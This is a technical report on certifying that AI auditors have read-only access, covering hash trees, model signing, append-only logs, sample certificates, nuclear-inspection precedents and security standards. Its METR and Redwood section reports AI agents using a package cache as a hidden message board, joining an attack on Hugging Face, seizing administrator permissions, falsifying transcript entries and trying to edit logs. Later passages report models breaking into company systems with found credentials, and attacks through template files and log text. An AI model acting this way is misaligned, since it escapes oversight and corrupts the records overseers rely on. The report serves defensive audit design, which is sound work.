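
### Building a hash tree

A single hash of a very large checkpoint is slow to compute. Functions such as SHA-256 need the result of each step before they can start the next, so extra processors don't speed them up. A mismatch also doesn't show which part of the file changed. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves both problems by hashing blocks of the file separately and then combining the hashes.

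Take a file with four blocks, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H:

1. Hash each block, which gives a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
2. Join the results in pairs and hash each pair, which gives p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. Hash that pair to get the root, r = H(p, q).

The root r depends on every block, so the two sides need to lodge only r. If the auditor later wants to check only block C, the company sends C, d and p. The auditor computes c from C, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares the result with the lodged value. To pass off an altered block, the company would have to find different data that leads to the same root, and nobody has publicly shown how to do that for SHA-256.

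For a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, in blocks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes), the tree has

2 × 10¹² ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 477,000 blocks.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. Eighteen levels would cover only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 blocks, but nineteen cover up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288. A proof for one block needs one 32-byte hash from each level, or

19 × 32 = 608 bytes.

At 2 GB per second, reading the whole file takes

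2 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. The hashing itself has to keep up with that speed. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights. At the same rate per weight, a trillion weights would take four and a half hours. With a tree, many processors can hash different blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to a GPU and hashed models up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

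If the company keeps every block's hash, about 15 MB in total, it can also find where a change occurred by following the mismatch from the root of the tree down to a single block of about 2.1 million weights. The pattern of changed blocks is evidence of the cause, since a disk error might alter one block, whereas training that updates every weight would alter nearly all of them.

Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor substitute for hashing the whole file. If 1 per cent of the blocks have changed, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but if only one block has changed, the auditor has to check 95 per cent of the file for the same chance. Saving a few minutes does not justify the risk of missing that block, since Lin and colleagues showed that one flipped bit can ruin a model.

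### Model signing

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever issued it. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The format lists a hash for every file in a release, such as the weights, settings and training data, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

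Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing models automatically during training. The training program gets a credential tied to its identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore, a free signing service, records the credential and the signature in a log that others can monitor, which makes it hard for a rogue insider to sign a model in the company's name unnoticed.

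For an audit, a signature from the day the checkpoint was saved is better than a hash from the day the auditor arrived, because it also covers the time in between. A company that holds its own key could alter the checkpoint and sign it again, but the log would then contain two signatures. A public log would also reveal how often the company saves checkpoints. A company that objects to this can run a private version of the service, which the format allows, and deposit the log's root hash with an outside party.

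Model signing is spreading faster than signature checking. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has worked with the model-sharing site Kaggle on signing models automatically as people upload them. But Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators still have to set up by hand any check on the models a server downloads. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models. The server would refuse to start if the signature was wrong. It would also refuse if the signature was missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature.

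A company that makes a copy for an auditor can hash it during the copying with almost no delay. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB file, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the download time, whereas reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53 per cent.

Kliukovkin points out that an attacker could substitute an older version of the model, or another model from the same signer, and the signature would still be valid. An auditor who asked for the checkpoint from 3 March therefore needs to check its name, version and hash as well as the signature.

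Signing only the weights leaves another gap. Software usually wraps a user's prompt in a template, which can contain further instructions, before passing it to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through template files, and notes that developers often change templates after signing the weights, so the model's behaviour can change while the signature stays valid. Signing the entire release and checking all of it at every use would prevent the attack. The hashes that the two sides lodge before an audit should also cover the entire release.

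### Logs that keep growing

A log's hash changes with every new entry, so the auditor needs to check that the old entries are all present, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach designed a hash tree that allows this check even if nobody trusts the log's keeper. The keeper publishes a new signed root whenever it adds an entry, and must be able to prove that each root extends the earlier ones.

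Suppose the log has four entries when the audit starts, and the auditor has its root, r. Two more entries arrive, E and F. The keeper hashes them as a pair, s = H(H(E), H(F)), and publishes the new root:

r′ = H(r, s).

To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the keeper sends s. The auditor combines s with the old root r and checks that the result is r′. If somebody had altered entry B, the left half of the new tree would no longer have the root r, and the check would fail.

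The proof is longer when the old log ended partway through a pair. Crosby and Wallach give an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven. The keeper sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one each for entries 3, 4 and 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the hashes covering entries 1 to 3, and the new root from all five. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first three entries, so those entries cannot have changed.

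These proofs stay small as the log grows. Crosby and Wallach could prove that an entry was present in a log of 80 million entries with about 3 KB of data. In the older method, a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash. The auditor has to follow every link, so the same proof would have needed about 800 MB.

Web browsers rely on such logs through Certificate Transparency, which records the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. When somebody submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period. Outsiders can check that the operator kept the promise and that each version of the log only adds to the previous one.

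An entry has no protection until a published root covers it. If an AI company publishes a root every evening, somebody could alter the morning's entries at lunchtime and the tree would not show the change. Producing roots more often takes little computing power. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core and signed a root for each.

A company could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a court. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) assumes that a log's owner may gain by leaving entries out or removing them later. Each log would pass its own consistency checks, so people have to compare the roots they have seen. Most designs leave this to "gossip" software that passes roots between users, but *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that the few existing versions were not suited to near-term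 use. An audit involves few people, so it would be simpler to have one outside party keep every root.

Crosby and Wallach's tree can also show that a search result is complete. Each entry carries labels, such as "security incident", and each hash higher up the tree also covers a summary of the labels below it. If an auditor asks for every incident, the keeper returns the matching entries with a proof that no other branch contains one. The same method lets a keeper delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This could help a company that has to remove personal data, which write-once storage can make difficult. However, the designers must choose the labels when they create the log, and investigators often don't know what they will need to search for until something has gone wrong.

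### What matching hashes can miss

Suppose an auditor's job overwrites a checkpoint at noon, an evaluation program loads the altered version at one o'clock, and the job restores the original at two. The morning and evening hashes match, even though the evaluation tested a different model. Hashing the checkpoint continuously would catch any change that lasted much longer than the 17 minutes each pass takes. A better method is to hash the weights whenever a program loads them and store the hash with the program's results, so that each evaluation score comes with evidence of which weights produced it.

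Gan and Ghodsi's software hashes weights as they arrive in the GPU's memory. It guards against tampering before that point, so it would miss a bit that flipped afterwards. Kliukovkin describes a similar gap on servers that check a model's files only once, at start-up, because another program with access to the same storage could change the files later.

The model that users reach may also differ from the stored checkpoint for innocent reasons. Developers often quantize a model, or round its weights to fewer bits, to run it on cheaper hardware. The quantized file has a different hash, and the original's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to recreate the quantized file from the original and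 compare hashes.

The problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four of the collections. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone, but after adding two missing settings they recreated seven of eight quantized files exactly. One compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. An AI company that serves a quantized model could record these settings and let the auditor repeat the conversion. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a mismatch cannot easily tell tampering from ordinary rounding differences.

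A mismatch in a stored file can also have an innocent cause. An engineer may have replaced the checkpoint, or a program may have saved the same weights in a new format, which changes the hash but not the model. Insiders sometimes do damage too. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models. To find out who made a change, the company needs its access log, which should itself be append-only so that the culprit cannot edit it. The log records only an account, so if an auditor changed a file through a job scheduler, the entry might show the scheduler instead of the auditor.

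Hashes also don't show whether a record was true when it was logged. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user could put garbage in the log. Their design ensures only that nobody can hide or alter an entry unnoticed once it is there.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Several of these limits affected an investigation at OpenAI in August 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had used the package cache as a message board in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on site over three visits. METR published their report on 26 August.

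#### Access through supplied datasets

The investigators had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff extracted the datasets they asked for. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

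This arrangement gave the investigators little opportunity to alter the originals. That helped because their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered the other 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies from its analysis agents but could not rule them out. If those agents had worked directly on OpenAI's systems, a reliable write block would have been essential.

The drawback, as with any supplied copy, was that OpenAI chose the data. The table shows how much its selection changed between visits.

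| Visit | Data supplied | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 cache entries, later about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to study them | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Slightly over 90% |

To estimate the share, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the final set, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Because this check compared two records from different systems, it could reveal missing transcripts without any hashes, although both records still came from OpenAI.

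The cache held about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the letters agents used to mark their messages, and examined the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. A searchable log of the kind Crosby and Wallach describe could have let them prove that the selection was complete, but only if somebody had chosen suitable labels before the incident.

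#### False, missing and possibly altered records

At least 96 transcripts, the 7 per cent mentioned earlier, contained false entries. In one, the recorded output was a word that the recorded command could not have produced. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some known cases, and they could not rule out subtler falsification.

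Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the agent's computing environment had reset and wiped its recent history. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from clues such as commands that displayed the date. An append-only log that recorded and timestamped each action as it happened would have avoided much of this work.

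The investigators could not rule out that messages were altered before OpenAI copied the cache on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the cache, which probably made it feasible to edit or delete messages in it. In the transcripts they had, the investigators saw agents try to do this but never succeed. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the cache, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. Many agents had also wanted to edit their own past transcripts. METR found no case in which one succeeded, but could not rule it out.

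OpenAI could have settled much of this doubt about the transcripts by lodging a root hash of its transcript store outside the company every hour. The investigators could then have checked whether the entries from 7 to 13 July were still intact when they received them. An agent that later took over the store could have added false entries, but it could not have rewritten the old ones unnoticed. The message board is a harder case because nobody would have thought to protect a package cache in this way before learning that agents were using it to talk to one another.

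In October, METR argued that AI developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents during three weeks of attacking it. An auditor who relies on a company's logs therefore needs to ask whether the company's own agents could write to them, as well as whether the auditor could.

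## What a certificate of read-only access can say

A certificate is a signed statement that a specific claim about a named system was true at a given time, based on the evidence it cites. A test suite, a policy proof or a pair of matching hashes would not be enough on its own to certify read-only access. Combining them helps only if readers can see which part of the claim each one supports.

### The argument behind the certificate

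Engineers often set out this kind of reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and lists its assumptions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* describes assurance cases as an important way to provide evidence of compliance. AI companies already write a version for their models, called a safety case. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should verify these safety cases. A certificate of read-only access needs a much smaller case, about the auditor's account rather than the model.

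Suppose the claim is that auditor-1 did not change four checkpoints and a set of closed logs during a two-week audit. The argument could have four layers.

| Layer | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | When the evidence lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No rule lets auditor-1 write to the files | A solver's proof | The storage software enforces the policy correctly | The policy or the account's groups change |
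| Route | Every request passes through a gateway that forwards only reads | Code review and network settings | No second route exists | The gateway or network changes |
| Attempts | Known kinds of write have no effect | Tests on a replica | The replica matches the live system | Software changes, or much stronger attackers appear |
| Outcome | The files had the same contents before and after | Hashes lodged with an outside party | The machine that computes the hashes is clean | Never, for those two times |

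A single stolen administrator login could defeat the first three layers in the table at once, so it would be wrong to treat all four as independent and multiply their chances of failure, a practice that Butler and Finelli criticised. The login could not defeat the fourth layer, because somebody else holds the hashes. The first three are still necessary, since hashes miss any change that someone reverses before the second measurement.

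The layers are also useful when their results conflict. If the final hash doesn't match, nobody can certify that the files stayed the same. Strong evidence in the first three rows would still be a reason to look for the cause among the company's own staff and programs before accusing the auditor.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an invented audit. Its annexes would hold the technical details.

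> Certificate of read-only access, 26 January 2027
>
> 1. **Claim.** The files in Annex A had the same contents at 09:00 UTC on 25 January 2027 as at 08:00 UTC on 11 January 2027. Using the methods in clause 3, we looked for ways the account auditor-1 could change them and found none.
> 2. **Scope.** Annex A lists four checkpoints and the agent logs that closed on 10 January, with their versions and hashes. We did not examine copies of the weights in memory, checkpoints from after 11 January or the record of the auditor's own access.
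> 3. **Evidence.** (a) A solver proved that version 41 of the access policy does not allow auditor-1 to write to any file in Annex A. (b) Between 4 and 8 January, 720 listed write attempts on a replica, made with auditor-1's permissions, left the stand-in data unchanged. Matching attempts from an engineer's active login succeeded. (c) The hashes from 25 January match those an outside party has held since 11 January.
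> 4. **Assumptions.** We assume that the gateway was the auditor's only route to the files, that the storage software enforced the policy correctly, that the replica differed from the live system only as Annex B describes, and that only the people and AI agents in Annex C used auditor-1.
> 5. **Expiry.** Findings 3(a) and 3(b) apply from 11 January until the company closed auditor-1 on 22 January. They stop applying as soon as the policy, the gateway or the account's groups change, or the account's login details are lost. We know of no such event.
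> 6. **Signatures.** The company signs for the gateway and Annex B, the auditor for Annex C, the testing laboratory for 3(a) and 3(b), and the outside party for 3(c).

The final hash comes three days after the account closes so that scheduled programs, such as the weekly report script, have time to run.

The statement "no write path exists" would cover every state the system could reach, for an unlimited time, through software that none of the signers has read. A single unknown kernel flaw would make it false on the day they signed it. The signers could defend "no write path exists in the policy model in Annex D", because a solver can prove that. "The auditor had read-only access" is nearly as bad as the unqualified statement, because readers cannot tell whether it refers to permissions, paths or effects. The signers should also not convert the 720 clean tests into a failure rate, because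 the 3/N bound assumes randomly chosen requests and these came from a list.

Each condition in the certificate gives people in a dispute something to check, though a company's lawyers may feel that so many conditions make it worth little. If the company later claims that the auditor altered a checkpoint, anyone with access to the file can hash it again, and a court can ask who else used the account. They could test the unconditional claim "no write path exists" only by looking for a write path.

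### Who tests and who signs

The company knows its own systems best, but it has reasons to avoid finding a weakness. If the audit produces embarrassing findings, the company might prefer a certificate that is easy to discredit. The auditor wants a clean certificate so that it can defend its report. An auditor that tests its own account would also be the first to know about any write path.

It therefore makes sense for a third organisation to run the tests, with both sides watching. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, goes further by separating evaluation from certification. In a 2025 case under the Swedish Common Criteria Evaluation and Certification Scheme, the licensed laboratory Combitech evaluated a product, and a separate certifier reviewed each version of Combitech's reports. An audit of one account may not justify two extra organisations,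 but a laboratory could reuse most of its work if several companies adopted the same gateway.

Splitting the signatures, as in the sample, ensures that nobody signs for a fact they could not check. The company cannot know whether an auditor lent someone a password, and the auditor cannot know whether an engineer left a second network route open. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing research that found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results. They also want auditors' pay to be independent of their findings, and the same rule should apply to the testers.

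The parties would still disagree over records of the auditor's activity. A complete list of the auditor's requests is excellent evidence of whether the auditor attempted any writes. But it also reveals what the auditor is looking for, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments to stop companies from observing or influencing tests. The outside party that holds the hashes could also hold this list, alerting the company immediately to any write attempt and releasing the rest only in a dispute.

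### The precedent from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors and the people they inspect have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector's instrument has to give true readings, but the facility's owner has to be sure that it will not disrupt operations or reveal secrets. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz) distinguishes certification, through which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use and will not leak sensitive information, from authentication, through which the inspecting side, or monitor, gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data.

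Both sides try to establish that the equipment performs the functions they agreed on and no others. Specific and complete requirements rule out any function they don't list. Both sides then compare each stage of the design with the one before it, from the requirements to the finished device. Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons, such as checking a program's hash against a trusted copy, from functional ones, such as checking whether source code does what the requirements describe. Exact comparisons leave very little doubt, but because functional ones leave more, he proposes testing them on deliberately altered designs to measure how often they reach the right answer, much as mutation analysis does for access policies.

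#### The last private inspection

Each side wants to be the last to inspect the equipment alone, because whoever has it last could tamper with it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this:

1. The two sides develop the equipment together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The monitor picks one at random for the inspection, and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal.
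4. The monitor examines the copy it took home as thoroughly as it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site, then use it.

The host has certified every copy, so it does not matter to the host which one the monitor chooses. A host that has tampered with some copies cannot control which ones the monitor takes apart. If one of ten copies is rigged, the monitor has a one in ten chance of using it. To be sure that the monitor uses a rigged copy, the host has to rig all ten, and then the copy the monitor takes home will also be rigged. The method depends on both sides guarding the copies throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that it can become cumbersome and expensive.

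Software is easy to copy, so an AI company's auditor could take away the read-only gateway's whole program and study it. It is harder to show that the gateway in the company's data centre runs the same program. That requires an attestation from the processor or a physical inspection.

Arms control is an imperfect comparison because AI auditors never act as hosts. MacArthur and colleagues point out that most treaties are reciprocal, so today's host behaves better knowing that it will soon be the monitor. Either side of a treaty can also veto the equipment, while a company can usually decline an AI auditor's terms. AI auditors are more like inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that civil nuclear material is not used for weapons. But the IAEA usually designs and authenticates its own equipment before the host certifies it, whereas in OpenAI's pilot, Transluce's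 staff work on devices that OpenAI provides. Brotz would count even a shop-bought laptop as the host's equipment if the host was the last to have sole control of it.

#### Copying data from an operator's instruments

The closest equivalent to read-only log access in nuclear inspections is the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia National Laboratories in the US developed with the European Commission. Inspectors normally use their own instruments, but lack of money or space sometimes makes that impractical. EDAS gives them a copy of the signal from one of the facility operator's instruments, such as a weighing scale.

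*Enhanced Data Authentication System* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) lists what each side needs. Inspectors want data that is accurate to the last bit, complete, authentic, meaningful and confidential. The operator's overriding requirement is noninterference, meaning the device must not drop, delay or alter any data on the original line, even if the device fails or an inspector tries to send a signal back through it. The operator must also be able to bypass the device at any time.

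Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe how the device does this in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*. The operator's wire runs unbroken through a plastic box 9.5 centimetres long. A small circuit senses the signal and passes it across an electrical barrier that lets data through in only one direction. A cheap computer on the far side timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy, then sends it to the inspector. The wire needs no power from the box, so it carries the operator's signal even when the box is off. The developers also found that the operator's equipment could still recognise the signal if the sensing circuit short-circuited.

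The test plan has separate tests for correct copying, normal operation, failures and tampering by either side. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre was to run these tests so that operators would not have to rely on the developers' word. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports an extended trial that they then ran with Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear sites in Europe, at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel plant in England.

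An AI company could copy agent logs for an auditor in the same way, by branching each entry as an agent produces it. Because the copying happens before the entry reaches the company's log store, the auditor could also use the copy to detect later edits by the company. This approach would share the main weakness of EDAS, whose prototype cannot detect that someone has unplugged the operator's cable. The prototype receives no data, and an inspector might assume there was no activity to record. A company could likewise run some agents on machines that the branch doesn't cover, and the auditor would need another source, such as records of computing use, to notice the gap.

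### What existing schemes cover

AU-9(6), "Read-only Access", is a control in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. It requires an organisation to give chosen privileged users read-only access to audit information, meaning the records of activity on its systems. myctrl.tools' *AU-9(6) Read-Only Access* reproduces the reason, which is to limit the damage such users could do, for example by deleting records to hide malicious activity. The control addresses the permissions an organisation grants, not write paths, and it doesn't cover model weights.

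Few organisations have to adopt AU-9(6). FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the controls in each of its three baselines, and AU-9(6) is in none of them. All three include a general duty to protect audit records from unauthorised changes. Only the most demanding baseline requires cloud providers to protect the records with cryptography and store them on a separate system. Another control, AU-7, covers the effects of reading the records. It requires that tools for searching and reporting on them do not alter their content or time order.

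NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, sets out procedures for verifying that organisations have implemented controls and that these achieve the desired results (NIST, 2022). Assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the mechanisms. A draft of the guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2021), warns against treating assessments as checklists or pass/fail results. In a related guide for government contractors, NIST lets customers set the depth and breadth of an assessment. One assessor could therefore agree to run all 720 write tests while another followed the same guide and tried far fewer, so a reader would learn little from "assessed against AU-9(6)" without the details.

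Common Criteria is better suited to a gateway. The developer specifies what the product should do and which threats it should resist, and a laboratory evaluates it at one of seven levels. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product and checks that it withstands attackers with basic resources. Level 7 also requires formal proof about the design. *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) describes the standard's aims as nearly identical to those of arms-control inspectors and hosts. A certificate for the gateway would still not show that the company installed it properly or closed every other route to the weights.

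Accounting firms produce SOC 2 reports, which cover an organisation rather than a product. A Type I report assesses whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI companies typically disclose such certifications on their websites. A Type II report could support a certificate of read-only access if its tests included the external auditors' user accounts, but the SOC 2 label alone does not show whether they did.

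#### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about an AI company. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Auditor's access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API access to several model versions, some documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
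| AAL-2 | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Several independent teams with full access, tamper-evident logging | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

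These levels rate how well an auditor can check a company, whereas a certificate of read-only access is about the auditor. But each higher level gives the auditor more access that could hide a write path. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. AAL-4 includes destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering, so an auditor at that level couldn't promise to leave everything unchanged, and the certificate would have to list the equipment the auditor may destroy.

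Their sample conclusions are good models for a certificate's wording. The one for AAL-1 gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access, and reports only that the auditors "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability.

#### Laws and published certificates

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This will create more auditor accounts, but requiring an audit does not establish what those accounts can change.

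Two articles of the EU AI Act are relevant, but neither requires proof that an evaluator could only read. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, which should include protection from tampering by visitors. Article 92 lets the European Commission, or experts it appoints, evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. The EU's code of practice for such models also has a commitment on responsibility for risk management. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their processes are adequate. A board could ask for a certificate of read-only access as part of that assurance, but the commitment does not mention one.

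Nobody appears to have published such a certificate for an AI company. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications up to 5 November 2026, includes model evaluations, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and attacks on monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no title about limits on METR's own write access. The nearest thing is METR's statement at the top of its Hugging Face investigation that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A statement about write access could have the same form and appear beside it.

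### What voids a certificate

#### Changed settings

Brundage and colleagues recommend "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status automatically when one of them changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amended approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. Read-only access is easier to certify this way than model behaviour, because the company can list the settings that matter and have a program compare them with the certified versions every hour. Any difference would suspend the certificate until somebody had repeated the relevant proof or tests.

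Restoring an old setting should also count as a change. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes how METR accidentally exposed a database query tool to the public in May. The tool was read-only and should have returned only public data, but a bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible. Some results from sensitive models were in the database by mistake. METR took the tool offline while responding to a wider attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher later reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen private data.

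#### Stolen credentials

METR's other incident began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. A fault in the server's app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI company had given METR. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

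The theft went unnoticed partly because METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, and the key had no spending limit. Auditors who run many agents inside an AI company will produce the same kind of activity, which could hide a theft there too.

If a similar theft happened to auditor-1, the assumption that only named people used the account would be false from the day of the theft. The certificate should therefore lapse from that day, even if nobody noticed the theft for three weeks. If the login truly cannot write, the thief could not use it to change the weights, and the hash comparison would remain valid. But the thief might try attacks that the testers never considered. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys, which would limit how much of an audit a theft could put in doubt.

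#### Accounts left open

The attacker in March also added a separate login key to the server to be able to return. Changing a password does not remove such a key. Hurel and colleagues treat access that outlives an audit as a separate risk. When an audit ends, the company should look for any remaining means of access, including extra keys, open sessions, running jobs and scheduled tasks. The testers can then try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. If an account in the sample certificate stayed open after 25 January, no hash comparison would cover the extra time it was open.

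#### AI agents acting for the auditor

An agent can break a certificate's assumptions without being told to. OpenAI (2026) reported that models under evaluation had acted inside both its own network and Hugging Face's. Willison (2026) summarises Google's account of three intrusions by its models during tests. In one, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said each model stopped once it determined that it had entered a real company's systems.

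If an auditor's agent uses an access key found in a log, it is no longer acting as auditor-1, so evidence about that account's permissions does not apply. Text that the agents under investigation left in the logs could also steer the auditor's agent towards actions nobody requested. The certificate should name each agent's model and version, the tools it can use and the networks it can reach. Replacing the model during an audit should count as a changed setting.

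Before the audit, the testers could plant a decoy key in a stand-in log and see whether the agent tries it. If it does, the auditor should not use the agent until someone fixes the problem. If the agent ignores the key, that is only weak evidence that it would ignore a real one, because it may have recognised the test. It is safer to search the logs for working keys and cancel them before any agent reads the logs.
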